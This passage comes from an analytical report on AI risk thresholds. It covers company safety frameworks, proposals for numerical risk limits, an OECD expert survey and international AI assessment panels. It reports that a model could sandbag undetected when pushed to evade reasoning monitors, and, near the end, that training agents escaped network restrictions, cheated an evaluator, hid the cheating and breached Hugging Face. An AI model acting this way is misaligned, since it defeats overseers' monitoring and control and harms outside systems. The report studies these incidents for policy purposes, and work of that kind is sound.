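OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it didn't say how likely such harm remained. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement. But if an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one would do so is

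$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59 .$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards might catch one that gets past the model. The calculation only shows why a refusal rate can't establish that a risk is small.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it instead of doing a very hard task, as the agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI stresses that the testers had instructed it to do this and that it broke fewer safety rules overall. But a clean test result is weaker evidence when the model is better at hiding what it is doing.

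OpenAI has since been stricter with Astra's successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The 2025 framework has no cyber threshold above Critical, so another rise in cyber ability could not have triggered a new level. In addition to testing what its models can do, OpenAI now wants stronger evidence throughout training that they behave as intended.

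### Anthropic's policy changes

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The reason for Anthropic's condition is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one may end up with the most powerful model. But the condition weakens the commitment when the race is closest, which is when companies are under most pressure to cut corners. Outsiders also can't easily rely on a threshold that binds only the leading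 company, since they may not know which company that is.

The other companies have similar concerns. Google DeepMind has written that its framework will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. OpenAI's framework has a section on "marginal risk" that says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. The threshold would stay the same, but crossing it would trigger less strict requirements.

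Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also depend on difficult judgements. In September 2026 the company found that it had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. The distinction is reasonable, because existing vaccines and treatments may not work against a new pathogen. But if a model helped a team alter a known virus so that a vaccine no longer worked, experts could disagree about whether the result was new, and Anthropic would decide. Outsiders often can't check such decisions because companies tend to rely on private tests, according to Anterola and colleagues. Complete openness isn't an easy solution, because publishing the details of a biological test might also help somebody build a weapon.

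### A threshold required by law and chosen by the company

The European Union has turned part of the Seoul promise into a regulatory requirement. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models.

For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, or explain why other criteria would work better. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must leave a margin of safety. It may go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable.

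The code doesn't say how much risk that is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code also asks companies to model risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term. Experts don't agree on what those methods are. Two companies could accept very different chances of the same disaster and both follow the code. The British nuclear regulator, by contrast, published its own limits on the risk of death and applied them to every plant.

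The European approach spares the Commission from having to invent a figure it can't defend, and the rule about an unreached tier forces companies to think ahead. OpenAI signed the code, and Astra has already reached the highest cyber level in its framework, so OpenAI presumably has to describe a higher one. But the EU has so far let companies decide how much risk Europeans should bear, even though it has the legal authority to make that decision and the power to enforce it.

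### The dangers on the lists

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, evaluators must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be one that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

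OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's SB 53. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 if it met the law's other conditions, but it would not be severe harm by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that other policies cover smaller harms.

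The conditions also exclude most slow harms. Political manipulation, for example, may change a society over several years, and evaluators would struggle to attribute the change to one model. OpenAI's 2023 framework included persuasion and set the Critical level at an ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this doesn't excuse the developer. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation later that year, and the European code requires signatories to assess it too, so the omission was OpenAI's choice.

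OpenAI also moved "long-range autonomy" to a list of research topics without thresholds of their own. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Fifteen months later, the danger became real when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework did already require protection against misaligned models once they reached the High level for cyberattacks and the company used them widely inside its own systems.

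Researchers now work largely within the companies' categories. Anterola and colleagues say they chose cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research because the main companies track them. Jackson and colleagues cover cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, but leave out job losses and biased algorithms. SB 53 lists similar dangers. The companies may not have caused all of this agreement. Biden's executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models before OpenAI published its first framework, and officials had worried about biological weapons for decades.

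The lists have also helped people learn things that companies might otherwise have kept to themselves. Journalists and officials could understand what the Astra announcement meant because OpenAI had publicly defined a Critical cyberattack ability. No company has made a comparable announcement about bias or political influence. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold of that kind in these areas, and it covers manipulation.

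### Knowledge and conflict of interest

A company that sets its own threshold also chooses the tests, judges the safeguards and earns money if it releases the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Nuclear plant operators also calculate their own risk, but an outside regulator sets the target and can challenge the calculation.

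The companies argue that somebody had to start setting thresholds and that only they had the necessary knowledge. In 2023 few outsiders could examine a frontier model before its release, and OpenAI published its first framework well before its models had the abilities it described. If the companies had waited for governments, they might still be waiting, given the outcomes of the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi.

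This justifies letting the companies start, but not letting them decide alone. Governments now have institutes that can test models, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra. Knowing what a model can do also doesn't give a company special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for regulation.

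Outside involvement is most clearly needed when companies revise their thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were reaching or approaching the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had good reason to rewrite it, since the old version never specified the safeguards for a Critical model. But OpenAI doesn't need anyone else's approval for the new version, even if it is weaker.

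## Proposals for a numerical limit on AI risk

A capability threshold defines when a model needs more protection, but not how much risk is acceptable once that protection is in place. OpenAI decided that its safeguards for Astra were good enough without saying how likely severe harm still was. Some researchers want governments or companies to put a number on acceptable risk, as nuclear regulators did in the 1980s. No government or leading developer appears to have done this for frontier AI, so the evidence consists of proposals, trial calculations and surveys of opinion.

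### A limit that informs decisions

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a company could use a risk threshold. It could use the threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk before release and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit. Most other industries with such limits use them this way. Or the company could use the threshold indirectly, to decide where to set its capability thresholds.

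In the indirect method, somebody first chooses the limit. Researchers then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm. One path might begin with terrorists stealing a model and end with them releasing a pathogen. The researchers use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company then mostly has to test what its models can do, which is much easier than estimating the harm they might cause.

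Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect method, with direct estimates as a check on whether capability thresholds are in the right place. In both uses, they want the limit to inform decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. It could also keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very useful or the company has good reason to doubt the estimates.

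That last exception is the weakest part of the proposal, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate that would delay a product. It would be safer if someone outside the company had to accept the reason.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in having a limit. Without a common measure, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. They concede that estimates alone would solve this problem, but estimates are easier to ignore when no limit obliges people to act on them. A limit also leaves companies free to choose their safeguards. Safeguards that a regulator prescribes now may soon be out of date, whereas a company that only has to meet a limit has a reason to look for cheaper and better ones. The disadvantage is that the regulator needs enough expertise to check every estimate and may have to produce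 its own.

Their main argument against relying on limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There have been few accidents to learn from, and researchers don't have a good understanding of why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse the models and where society is vulnerable.

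Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face a similar problem, since causing harm doesn't always make someone liable. Regulators would likewise have to specify which harms count. They think a limit on developers makes most sense when a single event could do great harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible.

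### What counts towards the limit

The right limit depends on how many risks it covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old ones. A limit meant for all the risks of AI would be too lax if a company applied it to biological weapons alone.

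Whoever sets a limit must also choose the period it covers and the effects it includes. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it could miss harm from terrorists, who might need several years to develop a weapon. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, such as harm to users or harm by criminals. This would exclude job losses caused by AI.

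For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they would usually limit the increase that AI causes. They want to measure this increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. But it is hard to choose a baseline for the increase. Suppose ten companies have similar models, and each compares the world with its model to a world with only the other nine. Each could truthfully report that its model adds very little risk, even though the ten together add a lot. For biological weapons, OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing against the tools available in 2021.

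### One in a million, for everyone on Earth

Regulators have mostly set their limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or comparing costs and benefits. Copying seems to be the most common method. Many regulators use the same limit on one person's risk of death, one in a million a year. They agree much less about large accidents. In one review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so a company could find a precedent for almost any limit it wanted.

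Even the popular figure of one in a million has surprising results when applied to AI. If it applies to each of the world's 8.2 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

$$8.2 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 8{,}200 \text{ a year.}$$

Under the same limit, a chemical plant with 10,000 neighbours could cause no more than 0.01 expected deaths a year. Each person is equally safe in both cases, but a model available worldwide exposes far more people. The 8,200 expected deaths could mean that AI causes 8,200 separate deaths every year, or that it has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody.

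Regulators can deal with the second possibility by adding a stricter limit for large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. The yearly limit is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. But if the rule were extended to 8.2 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1.5 in $10^{23}$, and no analyst could show that a company had met it.

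Whether 8,200 deaths a year is too many depends partly on what people get in return. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, but few people want to ban cars. Koessler and colleagues think a regulator would have to make three trade-offs.

- **Harms and benefits.** A regulator can allow more risk from a more useful technology. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit should justify each expected death by using figures from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. This would work badly for AI, because a scientific discovery may help many people who never pay the company that made it possible.
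- **The cost of safeguards.** A regulator can relax the limit when safeguards are expensive, or copy Britain's three regions of risk. Cost then matters only in the middle region, and no saving can justify a risk in the top one.
- **Uncertainty.** If a regulator wrongly blocks a harmless model, people lose its benefits. If it wrongly allows a dangerous one, the damage may be permanent. Koessler and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety that grows with how severe and irreversible the harm would be.

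Koessler and colleagues don't propose a number. They would prefer that regulators set the limit, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies. They also think regulators have better incentives, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company. If regulators don't act, Koessler and colleagues would still rather have companies set limits than have no limits.

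### A formula for added harm

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to turn this approach into numbers that outsiders could check. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability of success and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and adjust for how the company releases the model:

$$\text{added harm} = s\,(N_1 P_1 h_1 - N_0 P_0 h_0)$$

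$N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ the probability of success and $h$ the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The exposure factor $s$ is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers and lower if the company restricts access. It can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model, because people can then remove its safeguards.

In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 10,000 times a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Without AI, 2% of the attempts succeed. Researchers estimate that a new model would raise this to 3%, which means 100 more successful attacks and $100 million of added harm. The limit is $50 million, so the company can't release the model to everyone. It releases the model with restricted access instead, and the estimated exposure factor of 0.3 brings the added harm down to $30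 million.

| Success rate with AI | Added harm, public release | Added harm, restricted release | Restricted release meets the $50 million limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the estimate) | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |
| 4% | $200 million | $60 million | No |

If the true success rate with AI is 4%, however, the added harm is $60 million and the release breaks the limit, as it would at any rate above about 3.7%. Researchers would struggle to distinguish 3% from 4% by testing, because in 100 trials they would expect three successes at the lower rate and four at the higher. The exposure factor of 0.3 is just as important and probably harder to measure.

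### What the formula gives for cyberattacks

For their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues begin with the estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and then estimate how much a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords, shows how this works. They assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. AI adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of the additional ones succeed:

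$$80 \text{ million} \times 0.20 \times 0.12 \times \$10{,}000 = \$19.2 \text{ billion.}$$

The calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the original 80 million attempts. If their success rate also rose to 12%, phishing would cause another $16 billion of harm.

A public release of the model adds $67.9 billion a year in harm across all ten kinds of attack. Anterola and colleagues compare the added harm from each way of releasing the model with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53.

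| How the company releases the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access only for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Use only inside the company | Less than $0.01 billion |

To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues suggest this figure as a target for auditors, who would need to measure how often criminals pass identity checks, get around filters or steal customers' accounts. They don't claim that any real vetting system achieves it.

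They acknowledge the weaknesses of these figures. The exposure factors, AI's effects and the division into ten kinds of attack are mostly their own assumptions. For skilled attacks on large companies, they assume a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts. When they multiply estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh of that rate, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, scams and other simple attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

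Anterola and colleagues stress that, despite these doubts, a public release of Mythos Preview would cause more than $1 billion in harm a year, whether cybercrime costs the world $100 billion or $1 trillion annually. But by their figures, releasing a much weaker model that never completed the simulated attack would add about $49.9 billion a year, because most of the harm comes from simple crimes. A limit of $1 billion would therefore not separate Mythos Preview from models that hardly anyone considers catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that they are comparing a year's harm with a figure for a single incident.

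The proposed threshold is based on the simulated attack, which has 32 steps and takes place on a copy of a corporate network, rather than on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole attack, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, was distinguishable from zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, so both would have crossed the threshold in April 2026.

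Under the statistical test that Anterola and colleagues chose, a single completed attack crosses the threshold. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which they want evaluators to fix in advance. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. The threshold is still much easier to check than a claim about billions of dollars. But it is a capability threshold, which they say would stand even if their estimates of harm changed. The risk calculation gave them a reason to take the ability seriously but did little to determine where to set the threshold.

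### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and could not find a limit they could defend. For cybercrime, researchers can count attacks and losses and correct an estimate that turns out to be wrong. But modern history contains almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so researchers have no useful figure for the number of attempts. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate the probability of success at each stage, but there are no records to check their estimates against.

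Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers the whole process, that several companies accept, and on which models don't already score near the maximum. They found none. Models now do so well on some written questions about planning that the questions no longer distinguish between them, and practical laboratory skill is much harder to test.

The closest thing to a full test is a series of trials at Anthropic, which measure how much a model improves people's written laboratory plans. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. These changes may not reflect real differences between the models, because the trials were small and a model that recognises a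 test might deliberately do badly. An earlier study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI, but it used much older models.

An attack must succeed at every stage, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages. They argue that even a large improvement in planning may not matter much while the physical work remains difficult. The overall probability does stay small, but expected harm rises in proportion to it. Suppose the chance of successful planning rises from 25% to 100%, and everything else goes right once in 100,000 attempts. The overall chance of success then rises from one in 400,000 to one in 100,000. This makes the expected harm four times as large, which might be enough to exceed a limit if the attack could kill millions of people. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation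 is making the physical work easier, so they would not rely on its difficulty for long.

### A speed limit for AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make many other dangers worse, but it has no single path to harm that researchers could put into the formula. Anterola and colleagues therefore use the pace of progress. They propose that a company crosses the threshold if its models improve at least five times faster than an earlier trend for at least three months. They measure ability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests. If a company's latest model scores $C_2$ and an earlier one scored $C_1$, the pace is

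$$r = \frac{C_2 - C_1}{t_2 - t_1},$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the release dates.

The proposed limit of a fivefold speedup in progress was tested on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 a little over four months later, a pace of about 44 points a year. The pace between two earlier Anthropic models was about 16 points a year. Progress had therefore become about 2.7 times as fast, well short of the limit.

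Anterola and colleagues chose a factor of five so that all three leading companies could accept it. It comes from OpenAI's threshold. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its fivefold increase produces the same extra progress as Anthropic's doubling for a year:

$$(5 - 1) \times \tfrac{1}{4} \text{ year} = (2 - 1) \times 1 \text{ year.}$$

But a company that kept up Mythos Preview's pace for a year because of AI would cross only Anthropic's threshold. A minimum that every company can already accept won't make the least cautious company do much more than it does now.

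The test is attractive because outsiders can do most of the calculation from published scores. However, the earlier trend in the trial calculation comes from only two models, and a different pair might give a different result. Outsiders also can't tell from the scores whether progress sped up because of AI or because the company bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that much faster progress would be worrying whatever caused it, since society would have less time to prepare for each new model. The test also works only in hindsight, because a company that crosses the threshold already has the model that could speed up its research further.

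### What the OECD's experts thought

In September and October 2024, the OECD and two research centres surveyed experts about thresholds of all kinds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Of the 379 people invited, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents came from universities, governments, companies and civil society groups, but nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain.

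| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how people set them | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a limit | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
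| Thresholds should be at least partly numerical | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents agreed with Koessler and colleagues that a limit should inform decisions about release, but on average they were neutral on whether exceeding it should automatically block release. They were also less enthusiastic about numerical thresholds, with almost a third neither agreeing nor disagreeing that thresholds should be numerical, the highest share of neutral answers for any statement. They rejected leaving the choice of limit to governments alone. This is compatible with the position of Koessler and colleagues, who want regulators to set limits but are open to public consultation,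 though it suggests that many experts would want more than consultation.

They were also unsure where a number should come from. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all got lukewarm support, with ratings of about 0.6. Basing the number on the risks people accept in everyday life, as British regulators did in part for their nuclear limits, was rated −0.02.

The survey is weaker evidence for thresholds than these ratings suggest. It didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues admit that the questions may have implied that they were. Schuett had also co-written the 2024 proposal for risk thresholds, from which the survey took many of its definitions. Four respondents complained that the format left little room for people who rejected the survey's assumptions.

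The OECD also held a public consultation with open questions, which drew 45 participants. Thirteen of them discussed limits based on probability and severity, and some doubted that such limits could work. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

At the workshop in Paris in February 2025, people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers, researchers and officials from the EU's AI Office. The OECD's account doesn't record any agreement on a number. Several participants thought it was difficult to translate between a limit on risk and a threshold for capability, which Koessler and colleagues' indirect method depends on. Others warned against holding every danger to the same standard of evidence, because there is a long record of cybercrime but almost none of AI systems acting on their own.

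In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made more practical recommendations to the companies that had made promises in Seoul. They advised companies to set reasonable thresholds now and not wait for perfect data. Their eight categories of risk include weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption. A company that adopted all eight would need several limits, because there is no obvious way to add a biased hiring decision to a death. The OECD's respondents also favoured separate risk thresholds for different kinds of harm, giving the idea a rating of 1.22.

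### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability that a race to build highly advanced AI ends with humans losing control of the Earth. In 2025 he and three students proposed calling this probability the "Compton constant", and Tegmark put it at around 90%. He hoped that if several companies calculated it and reached similar answers, governments would feel pressure to agree on safety rules.

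The estimate draws on experiments in which weaker AI models supervised stronger ones in games such as debates. When the stronger model had a large advantage, supervision worked about half the time in the most favourable game and much less often in the others. These results are useful evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows, but they are far from enough to establish a probability for the whole world, which also depends on how companies supervise real systems, what goals those systems have and whether governments intervene.

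The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Some of his colleagues had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations gave a slightly lower figure. In her account, Compton set this limit before he knew the result. Tegmark's constant is only an estimate, and somebody would still have to decide how high a figure is acceptable. That decision hardly matters at 90%, which no sensible limit would allow, but it would matter a great deal if companies reported one in 10,000.

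The story may not be accurate. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted there had never been any such probability, because the physics showed the atmosphere could not catch fire. Compton's colleagues could settle the question with known physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how advanced AI will behave. Several companies could therefore agree on a figure only because they made the same assumptions.

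### Guesses, low estimates and hidden judgements

The strongest reason to distrust all of these numbers is that many of the probabilities are guesses. Defenders can reply that companies make a guess every time they release a model, and that writing it down lets other people criticise it. For example, readers can see that Anterola and colleagues' calculation attributes most of the harm to simple crimes, and they can dispute that. But when people quote a written guess without its assumptions, it can look like a measurement. Giving a range would be more honest than giving a single figure, but Anterola and colleagues have not yet calculated one that combines all their uncertainties.

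A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies could divide a risk into stages and ask a different expert about each. For a biological attack, one might judge the planning and another the release. No single expert could then easily steer the result. However, small biases multiply. If five experts each give a probability that is 20% too low, the final estimate is

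$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

of what it should be. Outside experts would help only if the company didn't choose them, and regulators would still need to check the work.

The complaint that numbers hide value judgements is also fair. Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion because that figure is in California's law. It probably came from political bargaining, but in their calculation it looks like a technical benchmark. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies make value judgements even without numbers, because they decide how much risk other people should bear whenever they release a model. They are right, but readers can see the judgement behind a number only if the people who chose it explain why. The American nuclear regulator did this when it published its reasons for choosing 0.1%.

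The history of nuclear power is also the best reply to people who think it is too early for limits on AI. People first discussed limits on nuclear power when the industry was young, and regulators adopted useful numerical goals despite great uncertainty. But American regulators never made meeting those goals a condition for a licence. The precedent therefore supports using a number to inform decisions, and gives little support to a rule that automatically blocks or permits a release.

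Nuclear engineers also had records of how often pumps and valves failed, even though hardly any reactors had melted down. Researchers have comparable data for cyberattacks, but very little for biological weapons or loss of control. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to start collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to inform later estimates. Existing laws will produce only some of this data, because reporting duties as narrow as SB 53's don't cover most near misses.

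## What international AI assessment panels may say about limits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a near miss that could inform future estimates. Two months later, a scientific panel created by the UN General Assembly published a study of the breach. The panel did not estimate how likely a worse incident was, and it proposed no limit because its mandate leaves that choice to governments. Most AI thresholds concern what a model can do, but the panel asked whether people can still stop the agents that run on it.

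### Two panels compared with the IPCC

Politicians have wanted an "IPCC for AI" since at least 2018, when France and Canada announced an international panel on AI modelled on the climate one. That plan became a looser partnership for joint projects, and calls for a panel resumed in 2023. Two bodies now do much of what supporters of a panel wanted.

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report on behalf of the countries that attended its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. Advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on it, but the writers had the final say over the text. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

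The General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is close to the IPCC's rule. The panel may not set rules or enforce standards.

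Both bodies are more independent of governments than the IPCC, whose summaries need governments' approval. No government can delete a sentence from the UN panel's findings. Their independence makes it easier to publish quickly and to include unwelcome conclusions, but it also means that no government has endorsed the result. A minister who has approved an IPCC summary can't easily disown it, and governments couldn't easily disown the acid rain maps they drew themselves.

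### What the 2026 reports contain on thresholds

Neither report proposes a limit on risk. The International AI Safety Report describes companies' capability thresholds as "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model gains a certain ability. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025, and the policies differ.

The UN panel's first report, published in July 2026, found that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded their own thresholds, but that no outsider verified those thresholds and no standard test existed for them. Government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. The panel therefore judged that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

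The panel applies its rule against prescribing policy fairly loosely. In its report, it calls for regulators to shift their attention from harmful content to the design of the systems that spread it, and says that companies need legal incentives to build safer products. It also wants human oversight to become a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when people can intervene and whether they can reverse what an AI system has done. This is policy advice in any ordinary sense, but the panel doesn't set limits on how quickly people must be able to intervene or how often they may fail.

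The report also covers many more harms than developers' safety policies do. Its seven areas include jobs, children's rights, elections and the thousands of languages in which AI works badly. It gives the example of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, which has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". No capability threshold would be triggered by that danger, because it comes from a lack of capability.

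The main omission is military AI, which governments excluded from the panel's mandate. The panel also treats military uses of chemical and biological weapons as outside its remit. For attacks by non-military groups, it concluded that AI is lowering the expertise required but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. Anterola and colleagues reached roughly the same conclusion when they looked for a numerical limit on biological risk.

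### The evidence dilemma

The best-known idea in both reports is the "evidence dilemma". Bengio's team used the phrase in the first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, and the UN panel cites the second edition when explaining it. If governments act before they have good evidence, they may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove. If they wait for better evidence, the harm may happen before they act.

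The UN panel's summary mentions only the second danger, that evidence may arrive too late to use. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* repeated that version for South African readers. The full report is more balanced, since it also describes the difficulty of making decisions now with too little science.

In Entman's terms this is a frame, but it contains no numerical threshold. It defines the problem as timing and the cause as rapid progress, and it favours remedies such as better tests, incident reports and independent evaluators. It doesn't specify when a minister should act, and both a cautious government and a reluctant one could quote it. Setting a threshold is one way out of the dilemma, because governments can agree on a response before the evidence arrives. They would still have to choose what evidence would be enough.

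### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested agents in cybersecurity, including on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI meant to keep the runs separate and restrict their network access. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents got around the network restrictions, communicated between runs, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and another company's systems, and did all this without a human directing the individual steps.

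About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They used an internal tool not designed for communication between agents, and some "sacrificed" themselves for the group. METR, which investigated the breach independently, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the scoring program worked, rather than looking for the answers to their test, as first reported.

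OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's own report on the incident gives 20 July as the date it discovered its agents' probable role.

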